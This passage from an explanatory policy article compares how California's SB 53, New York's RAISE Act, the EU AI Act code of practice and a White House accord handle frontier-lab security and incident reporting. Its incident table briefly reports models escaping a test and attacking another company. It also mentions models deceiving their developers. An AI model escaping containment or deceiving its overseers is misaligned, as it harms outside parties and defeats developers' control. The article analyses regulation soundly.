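The law sets no minimum for those practices. It doesn't mention packages, patching times or provenance, and a framework that honestly described a modest set of controls would satisfy it. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks but also to commit to less in them.

Labs have responded by keeping two sets of documents. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, covering weight protection and incidents among other subjects, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) did much the same in May, describing its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and the new *Frontier Governance Framework* as the account of how its practices fit the law. The new document has a chapter on security risk management and a section on reporting incidents.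 To know whether a promise is enforceable, readers therefore have to check which document it is in. Anthropic's mention of SL4, for example, is in its voluntary policy.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November that fines go up to $1 million for a first violation.

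Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits could fill the largest gap in the American rules, which is that nobody outside a lab now has to check that its security works. Their value depends on what auditors measure. If auditors check only whether a lab follows its own framework, a lab that promised "dependency scanning" would pass with either kind of scanning described above.

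### The European Union and the White House

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

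The code is more specific about software than SB 53. A signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. The recommended measures include regular software updates and patch management, again with no deadline, and independent security reviews. In a template drawn from the code, METR (2025) writes more loosely that outside assessment "may inform decisions" about going ahead with a model.

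Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation in California. But the Commission would first have to show that a lab's protection was inadequate, and the lab could easily dispute what counts as inadequate.

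Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could be the first to specify how quickly American labs should patch, or they might not cover dependencies. The standards will be voluntary, but companies that have already hired auditors would find them awkward to ignore.

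### Would a lab have to report incidents like those of 2026?

SB 53 counts theft or modification of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Under that rule, a foreign government could steal a lab's best model without the lab having to tell California, as long as nobody was hurt. The definition also covers catastrophic harm, loss of control that hurts somebody, and models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe.

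In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law broader than California's. It would count any unauthorised copying of a model's weights, or deliberate malicious modification of them, as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. The EU's code also goes further than California's law. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and lists the theft of weights as an example.

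The table applies the three definitions to what happened in 2026 and to two cases that nobody has reported. Several answers are interpretations because no court or regulator has ruled on them.

| Event at a lab | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials and exposed signing certificates, as at OpenAI | No | Probably not | Probably not |
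| Stolen source code, as alleged at Mistral | No | Arguable | Probably not |
| Models escape a test and attack another company, as at OpenAI | Only if the deception rule applies | Probably | Unclear |
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | No | Yes, within five days | Yes |
| Weights deliberately altered, nobody hurt | No | Probably | Yes |

New York modelled much of its law on California's. If regulators interpret New York's definition of an incident the same way as California's, the 72-hour deadline will require labs to report sooner but won't expand the range of events they must report.

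These reports go to governments rather than the public. California will publish only anonymous summaries, and the reports required by the EU go to the European Commission. The rules therefore wouldn't have replaced the notices that OpenAI and Mistral issued to their customers in the spring.

Securities law may lead to more disclosure than AI law. US rules require listed companies to announce a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Google, Microsoft and Meta are already listed, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares. The theft of model weights would almost certainly be material to a company whose value rests on them. The theft of a researcher's password or the loss of a week of training to a bad package probably wouldn't be, so the smaller incidents that other labs could learn the most from could stay private even at listed companies.
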